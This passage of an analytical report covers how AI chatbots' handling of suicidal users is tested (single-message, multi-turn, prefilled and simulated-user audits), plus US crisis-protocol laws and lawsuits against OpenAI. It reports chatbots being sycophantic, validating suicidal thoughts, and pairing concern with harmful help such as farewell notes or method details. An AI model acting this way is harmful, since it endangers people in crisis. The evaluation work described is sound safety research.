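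It is less certain that a higher score means a better reply. Replies the clinicians said they would send to the person met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they would not send. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies to send. A developer can use the score to find missing steps, but should ask clinicians to read whole replies before concluding that one model's replies are better than another's.

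In the longer conversations, the judges scored only the final reply. If a model gave a helpline number in its first reply but did not repeat it in its third, it got no credit for giving the number. This happened in 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample of 200. The rule makes sense if the danger has grown since the first message, but repeating the same number in every reply can feel like a brush-off. Crediting a step in any reply would have marked another 13.5% of criteria as met. Clinicians' verdicts matched the final-reply rule more closely, but the clinicians had been told to grade only the final reply, so the match does not show which rule is better.

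Longer conversations scored 68.5% on average and single messages 74.2%. The final-reply rule, harder scenarios or stricter checklists may account for some of this difference, so it is not evidence that models get worse as a conversation goes on. Three fixed messages are also too few to test for such a decline. Simulated users are better suited to that test because they can react to what the model says.

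All the conversations are in English and the checklists assume American services, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would do in other languages or countries. Every conversation also portrays someone in psychological crisis, so DistressBench cannot measure how often a model overreacts to ordinary sadness. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts, says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and left everyday mental health conversations largely unexamined. A developer needs both kinds of test, because a model could improve its DistressBench score by treating every unhappy user as suicidal.

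Rein and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so no crisis banner could appear. In the consumer apps, some users would have seen a banner with a crisis line beside a reply that lacked one. The recognition-action gap may therefore overstate what app users miss, although a banner would not raise the low de-escalation scores. Transluce, which had privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has studied how the interfaces most evaluators use differ from the apps.

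The interface can also lower a model's score for reasons that have little to do with its replies. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 7.5% of attempts, and each blank scored zero. The pattern suggests that a filter stopped the reply before or as the model wrote it, but the researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. Replies were blank in 34.2% of attempts in conversations about escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those in the suicide-planning subcategory.

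Fable 5.1 returned far fewer blank replies (1.7%) than the older version and scored higher overall (71.6% against 69.4%). But on the conversations that both versions answered, the older one scored higher (74.9% against 72.6%). Comparisons of model versions should report blank replies separately, because a change in the filter can hide a decline in the quality of the replies the model writes.

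## Testing long conversations and indirect requests

A model that answers a first message well can still answer the thirtieth badly. For each reply, a language model processes the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, and produces text that fits what came before. If it has spent an hour agreeing that nobody understands the user, another agreeable reply fits better than a change of direction. Users may also reveal their risk across several messages. Someone might mention losing a job, ask twenty messages later who could look after their dog, and then ask for help with a letter to their sister. Each message is ordinary alone, so the model has to connect them to detect the risk.

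Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier context affects chatbot replies in *DelusionEval*, which uses real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm. Longer context substantially raised the rate of harmful replies, and larger or newer models did not consistently do better. The test concerns delusions, so the effect may differ in size for suicidal disclosures.

### The developers' own scores

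In December 2025, Anthropic published results from three tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. The single-turn test used one message. The multi-turn test checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided refusing or revealing too much. The third test used prefilling, which gives a model an earlier conversation as if it were its own. These were real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded poorly.

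The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored nearly as well as its successor on single messages, but 30 and 55 percentage points lower on the longer tests. A company that tested only single messages would have had little reason to worry about the model. None of the models refused more than 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, so their single-message scores did not come from refusing everything.

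Anthropic calls prefilling the harder test because a model tends to stay consistent with text it processes as its own, but Opus 4.5 scored higher on it than on the multi-turn test. The two tests use different conversations, so the scores don't show that Opus 4.5 is better at recovering from a bad start than at avoiding one. The 91% prefilling score also doesn't estimate how often users get a good reply, because a newer model might have kept those conversations from going wrong.

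Opus 4.5 corrected course much less often in another prefilled test, on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It did so in only 10% of those conversations, although Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. A sycophantic model may agree with a suicidal user that their situation is hopeless.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It estimated that replies falling short of its rules had become 65% less common in live traffic.

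Clinicians who compared the new model's replies with the older GPT-4o's found 52% fewer undesirable answers on suicide and self-harm. But across OpenAI's mental health reviews, experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A different group of clinicians might therefore reject some of the replies that passed, so the 91% figure is best read as compliance with OpenAI's written rules.

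OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The accompanying chart covers conversations in which users ask for self-harm or suicide instructions. A model can do well on that test by withholding the instructions, even if it does little to support the person.

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own standard for a good reply, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Both have since released newer models, but the 2025 scores are still evidence that models improved and that long tests can reveal weaknesses that short ones miss.

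### How a simulated-user test works

Testing a chatbot over a long conversation requires someone to play the user, and many researchers now use a language model for this. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source test of this kind from Spring Health, a mental health company. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) then compared the test's ratings with those of clinicians.

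The test starts with one of ten personas that clinicians wrote. Each has a background, symptoms, a level of suicide risk from none to immediate, and a style of disclosure from guarded to open. The personas with no risk show whether a chatbot treats ordinary distress as a suicidal crisis.

A language model then plays the persona and talks to the chatbot. In the validation study, a conversation could last up to 20 turns or 4,000 words. The chatbot always took the last turn, so that it could respond if the simulated user disclosed something late.

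Next, an LLM judge reads the transcript and checks five things: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, kept the conversation supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. The judge rates each one as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", unless it is not relevant.

The worst behaviour decides the rating. A chatbot that gives a crisis line early on but later tells the user that they need nobody except the chatbot would be rated "high potential for harm" for boundaries, however kind its other replies were. DistressBench's point total has no such rule.

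For the validation study, Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six Spring Health clinicians rated the conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o, the main judge model, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus, and three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

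Agreement was good overall, but the judges were weaker at finding the most serious failures. Depending on the model, they missed 15% to 23% of the cases in which the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm". A developer should therefore have clinicians read some of the conversations that pass. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one had chosen "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

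The chatbots' most frequent serious failure was not checking whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. The main judge gave half of the 90 conversations a "high potential for harm" rating for this reason. The chatbot failed to point the user to a specific 24-hour crisis service in 12.2% of conversations, and shared information about possible methods in only 2.2%. As in DistressBench, the chatbots were better at withholding dangerous information than at taking the steps clinicians wanted.

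The result also depends on what the rubric requires. A model that followed Anthropic's April 2026 instruction to avoid safety assessment questions would tend to fail this part of VERA-MH, although I think the rubric's rule is better.

### How concern builds up

Simulated users can also put pressure on a chatbot. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes an audit called SIM-VAIL. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a harmful belief confirmed, playing down symptoms or getting help with a risky action.

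Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a safety failure. It ended each conversation when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. The researchers ran all 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 mental health dimensions, including failure to respond properly to self-harm.

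Concerning chatbot behaviour increased as conversations went on. The rise was steepest for users with mania or psychosis and more gradual for those with depression. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some worsened slowly, some went wrong soon after the first turn, and others got worse and then recovered. Concerning behaviour was significantly lower with simulated users who had the same aims but no mental health vulnerability.

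Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the pattern to replies that seem supportive but reinforce the user's particular problem. For example, reassurance is usually kind, but someone who fears abandonment may keep coming back for it until they depend on the chatbot. A judge who saw only one of those replies might find nothing wrong with it.

The simulated users in SIM-VAIL were trying to produce a failure, and their later messages may have been harder to answer, so the rise does not show how much harm length causes by itself. To separate the effect of length from that of harder messages, a researcher could end a short conversation and a long one with the same message. SIM-VAIL is better evidence of how chatbots can fail under pressure than of how often they fail with ordinary users.

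Researchers found that intervening early could reduce concerning behaviour, with effects that lasted for the next five turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. A developer may therefore get more from correcting the first worrying reply than from waiting for an obvious crisis.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, at 1.02. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok's. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9. Reassuringly, this was still below every other chatbot's original score, although those scores came from a different judge.

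The researchers also collected 488 ratings of individual turns from 27 clinicians. The correlation between the judge and a clinician was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was about as reliable as one more clinician, but clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning. Detailed instructions like those in VERA-MH may improve agreement, although the two studies measured it differently.

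### Concern and harmful help in one reply

The largest audit came from Transluce in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, each about 20 messages long, between 157 users in crisis and 77 model variants from eight developers. The models dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots.

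In Transluce's simulated conversations, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support significantly more often than earlier models. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This independent result supports the improvement that Anthropic and OpenAI reported from their own tests. However, Transluce could test the older models only through the programming interface, because the consumer apps no longer offered them, and those models may have behaved differently with the apps' safeguards.

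Transluce compared models available both in consumer chatbots and through a programming interface. It found that the chatbots were not generally safer, apart from their crisis banners. Tests that use the programming interface, such as DistressBench, may therefore be a reasonable guide to the written replies people see in the apps.

Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, the user might ask for a story about suicide with details that match their own life, or for help with farewell notes.

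According to Axios, Transluce also found that models increasingly combine concern and harmful help in one reply. For example, a reply may urge the person to seek support and then supply the farewell note they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to provide such material without expressing concern. But a test that gives each reply a single score might rate this kind of reply as middling, so the judge needs to assess the support and the harmful help separately.

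Chatbots shouldn't refuse all fiction about suicide, because many writers deal with the subject and some people write about painful feelings in order to understand them. Transluce treats creative writing as a grey area but counts help with farewell notes as practical support for preparing to die. When details in a story suggest that it may be about the user, I think the chatbot should pause and ask how they are. If they appear to be preparing for their own death, it should decline to write the piece but keep talking with them.

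Trained psychologists can also test how chatbots respond to indirect signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, a benchmark from the company Mpathic in which psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots. Licensed clinicians write scenarios with both explicit and subtle signs of risk. Mpathic then assesses how well the chatbot detects and interprets the signs, and looks for both helpful and harmful behaviour. Psychologists can improvise in ways that a language model may not, but they cannot hold 50,000 conversations, so human role play is most useful for finding new kinds of failure. Researchers can then use simulated users to test many models for those failures.

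### From suicidal thoughts to plans

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user moves from passive thoughts of suicide to an explicit plan. Most of the researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The team tested four general-purpose chatbots and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika through their public interfaces between May and July 2026.

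A language model played six personas, from teenagers to an elderly widow, with backgrounds and language suited to Singapore. Each persona had one version with suicidal thoughts and another with a suicide plan. The researchers kept ten conversations of 20 turns for every combination of persona, stage and product. They tested three Character.AI characters (a therapist, a best friend and a bully) separately, which brought the total to 960 conversations.

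GPT-5.4 judged whether the chatbot recognised the risk and checked its replies for nine harmful behaviours. These included giving dangerous information, confirming harmful beliefs, taking the place of professional care, and minimising the problem. A harmful behaviour still counted if the same reply also contained protective behaviour, so the method can catch the mixed replies that Transluce described.

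| Product | Five or more harmful behaviours | Risk recognised, ideation | Risk recognised, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0–92.5% | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% |

The first column gives the share of conversations in which the judge recorded at least five instances of harmful behaviour, which was 76.7% for Replika. The companion apps averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots. The companion apps often listened without judgment but rarely referred people to crisis help. Referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

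Still, a general-purpose chatbot was not necessarily safer. Grok recognised the risk in every ideation conversation, yet 65% of those conversations contained five or more harmful behaviours, and the share rose to 100% at the planning stage. For GPT-5.5, the share fell from 23.3% at ideation to 10.0% at planning, which is consistent with a model that responds more carefully when danger is explicit.

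Claude's lower recognition at the planning stage may be partly due to a stricter scoring standard. A conversation could not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed the risk in even one message about a plan or an attempt. This rule did not apply to conversations without such messages.

The study gives less evidence that its judge is reliable than VERA-MH or SIM-VAIL does. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but they did not check whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as one of the products it judged. SIM-VAIL, which used judges from Anthropic and tested older versions, also put a Claude model at the safest end and a Grok model at the least safe end. I would trust that broad ordering more than any of the exact percentages.

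Transluce found that recent models almost never facilitate suicide, while Liao and colleagues found at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations with even the safest product they compared, Claude Sonnet 5. Liao and colleagues' list of harmful behaviours is much broader than facilitating suicide, and a conversation would count as harmful if a single reply minimised the user's distress. The two audits can both be right if the worst replies have become rare but poor ones are still common.

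### What a clean result can rule out

A chatbot may pass every conversation in a test and still have a failure rate that matters. If *p* is the true failure rate and *n* is the number of independent conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, a test of 300 conversations has about a 5% chance of showing no failures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

Researchers can turn this into an upper limit. They look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

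upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

The table applies the formula to tests of different sizes. The third column lists audits that used about that many conversations per chatbot. An audit's inclusion does not mean that its chatbots had no failures.

| Conversations with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Similar number per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Bentley and colleagues |
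| 90 | 3.3% | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
| 120 | 2.5% | Liao and colleagues |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 650 | 0.46% | Transluce, on average |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | |

Even the largest audit has fairly few conversations for each of its 77 model variants. A limit of 1% also allows many failures in a popular product. If 1.35 million people a week disclosed suicidal planning or intent, as NPR estimated for ChatGPT, and 1% of them received a seriously harmful reply, that would be 13,500 people a week.

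The real uncertainty is usually greater than the formula gives, because conversations in a test are not fully independent. Ten conversations with the same persona may all miss the same weakness. A test with 300 different simulated users would be more informative than one with ten users and 30 repetitions each. The limit also applies only to the kind of conversation in the test. If every simulated user writes in English and discloses openly, finding no failures is little evidence of how the chatbot would respond to someone who hints at suicide in Tamil.

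Small samples also make it hard to rank similar models. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 5's 10.0% and GPT-5.5's 16.7% correspond to 12 and 20 of 120 conversations. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but not the gap between either model and Grok.

Developers can find rare failures faster by choosing difficult cases, as OpenAI did, but the failure rate in those cases is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary users. To estimate that rate, they need a representative sample of conversations.

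### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

Clinicians find many simulated users believable, at least in short extracts. In SIM-VAIL's ratings, they judged 44% of exchanges genuine, another 36% broadly plausible, and only 1% clearly artificial. The VERA-MH clinicians, who read whole conversations, were less impressed. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median rating was 4 for how realistically the user presented mental health concerns but 3 for how realistically the user communicated. Some said the least realistic feature was repetition, which is easier to notice over 20 turns than in one exchange.

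A simulated user may be believable but not match its assigned persona. The VERA-MH clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the persona's intended level 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were lower than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. A developer might therefore think a chatbot had passed a test with guarded users, whom it is most likely to misjudge, when some of those users had spoken quite openly.

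Safety rules can also limit what a simulated user says. The instructions for *SimAI* (2026), a simulator of mental health patients, require suicidal thoughts to remain "passive and vague", with no intent, plan or method. This precaution is sensible, but it means the simulator cannot be used to test how a chatbot responds to someone with a plan. In one of the 90 VERA-MH conversations, the model assigned to play the user refused.

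*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) finds that synthetic crisis-line conversations lack the dynamics of human interaction. Simulated users also usually answer every message immediately, whereas a real person may fall silent, change the subject or close the app and return days later. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates part of this by spreading a relationship over 60 sessions. It introduces a crisis after the thirtieth session and tests whether the model accepts the user's unsupported claims to have recovered. Few of the larger audits come close to that length.

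Prefilling avoids some of these problems because the earlier messages come from real people. But those people cannot react to the new model's reply, so the test shows whether the model can change direction but not whether the conversation then improves. Simulated users can react, but perhaps not as a suicidal person would. A developer can use both methods, and should compare the simulated users with real disclosures on how directly people speak, how long they stay in the conversation and what they do after the chatbot suggests help.

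## Legal duties and lawsuits

Developers can choose which of these tests to run, but California and New York now require operators of "companion" chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Families and state governments are also suing OpenAI under broader laws on defective products and consumer deception, which do not depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

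### What the crisis-protocol laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and California's on 1 January 2026 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The table summarises the texts of the two laws, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025) and *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025).

| | California | New York |
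|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across interactions | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
| Protocol | Prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm |
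| On a disclosure | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Publication | Details of the protocol on the operator's website | None |
| Reports | Yearly from 1 July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | None |
| Enforcement | People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day and a court order |

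Neither law requires the operator to contact a relative or emergency services, or to have a person read the conversation. New York's law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", so the protocol it requires must cover non-suicidal self-injury. California's law does not define the term.

California requires operators to report their protocols for prohibiting "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this could lead a cautious operator to stop its chatbot from asking whether someone is thinking about suicide, a question that clinicians recommend. The legislature more likely wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, since the same law requires a referral, which is itself a response to the disclosure. New York's instruction to "address" suicidal thoughts leaves more room for a supportive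 conversation.

The California reports will contain the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and a description of the operator's protocols, but no personal information. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to have regular independent audits. A count of referrals shows how often the system acted, but not how many disclosures it missed, because a low count could mean either few disclosures or poor detection.

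The fixed penalties are small for a large developer. At New York's maximum, a year-long violation would cost about $5.5 million. A court order to stop offering the product would matter far more. California's minimum of $1,000 per violation could add up if many users sued, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. Complying with the California law does not protect a company from other claims, because the law adds to existing duties.

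Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Washington's definition of a companion chatbot as similar to California's. Both states will allow individuals to sue, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) gives Oregon's damages as $1,000 per violation. Gluck notes that the two laws also cover chatbot design and techniques for keeping users engaged.

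### Whether the laws cover general-purpose chatbots

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker calls it. ChatGPT responds in a human-like way and can remember details between chats, and some people use it for emotional support. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for much more. Based on the wording alone, there is a strong case that the law covers them.

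The main argument against this comes from the bill's history. Another analysis by the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers explicitly market as companions. A court could infer that legislators had only companion apps in mind. But the law does not mention marketing. Legislators also wrote exceptions for some video game characters and voice assistants, and could have added one for general-purpose chatbots.

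New York's law is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship in all three of the ways listed in the table. A general-purpose chatbot may remember its users and discuss personal matters without asking many unprompted questions about their emotions. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could rely on that exemption, although its October 2025 description of ChatGPT as a supportive space would weaken the argument.

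A chatbot that often asks how users are feeling may be more likely to count as a companion under New York law. This is not a good reason to avoid asking about safety after a disclosure, because that question responds directly to what the user said.

Given the uncertainty, developers of general-purpose chatbots should assume that at least California's law applies to them. The three largest already provide referrals and banners, so the extra cost would be modest. The duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available to users, so a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model would need its own protocol.

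### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, written by its lawyers at Edelson PC, the family alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The family alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in relatives, gave him information about methods and offered to help draft a farewell note. It blames design choices such as flattering replies, a memory of personal details and a tendency to prolong conversations.

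The complaint also challenges OpenAI's written rules, alleging that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users a space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. The family argues that this change put engagement ahead of safety. The tests by Goel and colleagues give little support for going back to refusals, since models can engage safely with good instructions. But if ChatGPT gave a suicidal teenager information about methods, as alleged, that would be a serious failure under either policy.

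The family further alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while he was using ChatGPT, but never stopped a conversation. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If these figures are right, even a very high threshold would have given OpenAI several chances to respond. The complaint also states that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0%, so no threshold would have caught it. A score does not show that anyone at OpenAI saw the message, and the court would have to decide what the company knew at the time.

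OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and to trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it people ignored his requests for help (Claims Journal, 2025). *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) quotes the company's argument that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI noted that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the family quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

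Both accounts could be partly true. ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still given him dangerous information, just as the models in Transluce's tests expressed concern while also giving harmful help. Proof that some replies were harmful would not settle whether they caused his death.

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had let through some replies they should have blocked. It did not admit that this happened in Adam's case or that it was legally responsible for his death.

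The court has not yet settled these questions. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to handle *Raine* and 11 other suits together. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which also paused the cases until a new judge took over. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

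The group of cases has since grown. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) counted about two dozen suits and reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all concern suicide. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

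Strict product liability applies to products, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed. That ruling does not bind the California court, and it did not decide whether the claims were true.

### The suits by nine states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Its attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation, which Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reported in May. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed their own suit. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that these states coordinated their filings, share lawyers and use many identical passages.

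In the October suits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. Their examples of harm include ChatGPT encouraging or assisting suicide, or failing to discourage it. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

A state can generally sue a company over allegedly misleading safety claims without proving that its product caused a particular death, so these suits may avoid the hardest question in *Raine*. They also make a developer's public statements a legal risk, so a company that advertises its crisis safeguards should be able to show how often they work.

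### When a chatbot is the only one told

Some families choose not to sue. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman in NPR's August report, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents, Laura Reiley and Jonathan Rottenberg, decided against a lawsuit, and Reiley, a journalist, is campaigning for the industry to change. She believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. This cannot be determined from the conversations, because nobody knows whom Sophie would have confided in without the chatbot.

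Neither the California nor the New York law was in force when she died, and neither would likely have made much difference. The specific step both laws require after a disclosure is a referral, and ChatGPT had recommended 988. A company could make every required referral without anyone in the user's life learning of the danger.

Giving chatbot companies the same duties as therapists would not be enough, because Harry was a character in a chat and OpenAI had not assigned a clinician to take responsibility for it.

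When a user has told no one else, the chatbot should do more than repeat a helpline number. It can ask whether anyone knows, then help the user tell a specific person. Rottenberg had a therapist who did not know she was suicidal. A chatbot could offer to help someone in that position write a short message to their therapist, and ask in later chats whether they had sent it. Lawmakers could require this kind of help without requiring companies to contact anyone against the user's wishes. It would not help everyone, and if a user refused and seemed in immediate danger, the company would still have to decide whether to call emergency services.

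### The risks of knowing and of not looking

A company that detects disclosures creates records that may later become evidence against it. In *Raine*, the family's lawyers use the alleged 377 flags to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and failed to act. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his explanation that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about.

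Companies can also defend themselves by arguing that they did not know about a danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A company could make the same argument about a user who died by suicide, but it would be less convincing if the company's system had flagged that user.

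A company that chooses not to monitor conversations also takes a legal risk. Failure-to-warn law generally covers dangers that a company knew or should have known about. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of doing too little safety testing and failing to act on warnings from insiders. Offering a product covered by New York's law with no detection at all would violate that law. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that California's law may also require operators to monitor conversations in real time.

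Human review of chats has also led to a lawsuit. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI could therefore be sued both for reading too many conversations and for failing to act on them.

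These risks may plausibly lead companies to study disclosures less or keep fewer records, but this is an inference, as none of these filings or rulings establishes that a company avoided an analysis because it feared being sued. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal conversations two months after the Raines sued. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats for Transluce's audit while OpenAI was facing several suits. OpenAI also announced parental controls and alerts after the Raine suit, which suggests that litigation can push a company to look more closely at these conversations. But the public would not normally hear about a study that a company's lawyers had stopped. Internal documents disclosed in the lawsuits may eventually show whether this has happened.

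Records can also help a company. OpenAI's claim of more than 100 referrals relies on saved chats with Adam. The most damaging record is probably a long series of flags with no response, so a developer should record how it responded to each flag.

Lawmakers could also reduce any incentive for companies to avoid studying these conversations. Since 2005, a US federal law has kept certain hospital safety analyses confidential so that staff can study mistakes more openly, while leaving the original medical records available to patients who sue. A similar rule for chatbots could keep a company's analysis of its failures confidential but still give families access to the conversations and any flags on them. The rule would need narrow limits, because a company could otherwise withhold damaging evidence by labeling it safety research.

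## Where disclosures drop out of usage studies

A family that sues may obtain a company's records of one person's disclosures, but everyone else depends on published research, and the large studies of what people do with chatbots contain very little about suicide. There is little in the companies' published methods to suggest that they deleted these conversations from their data. Anthropic and Microsoft describe no filter for suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI's listed exclusions are based on accounts and deleted chats, not topics. Disclosures more often go missing because a study's definitions do not cover them, they fall in a group too small to report, the sample leaves out certain users, or outsiders cannot search the data.

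### What the main studies covered

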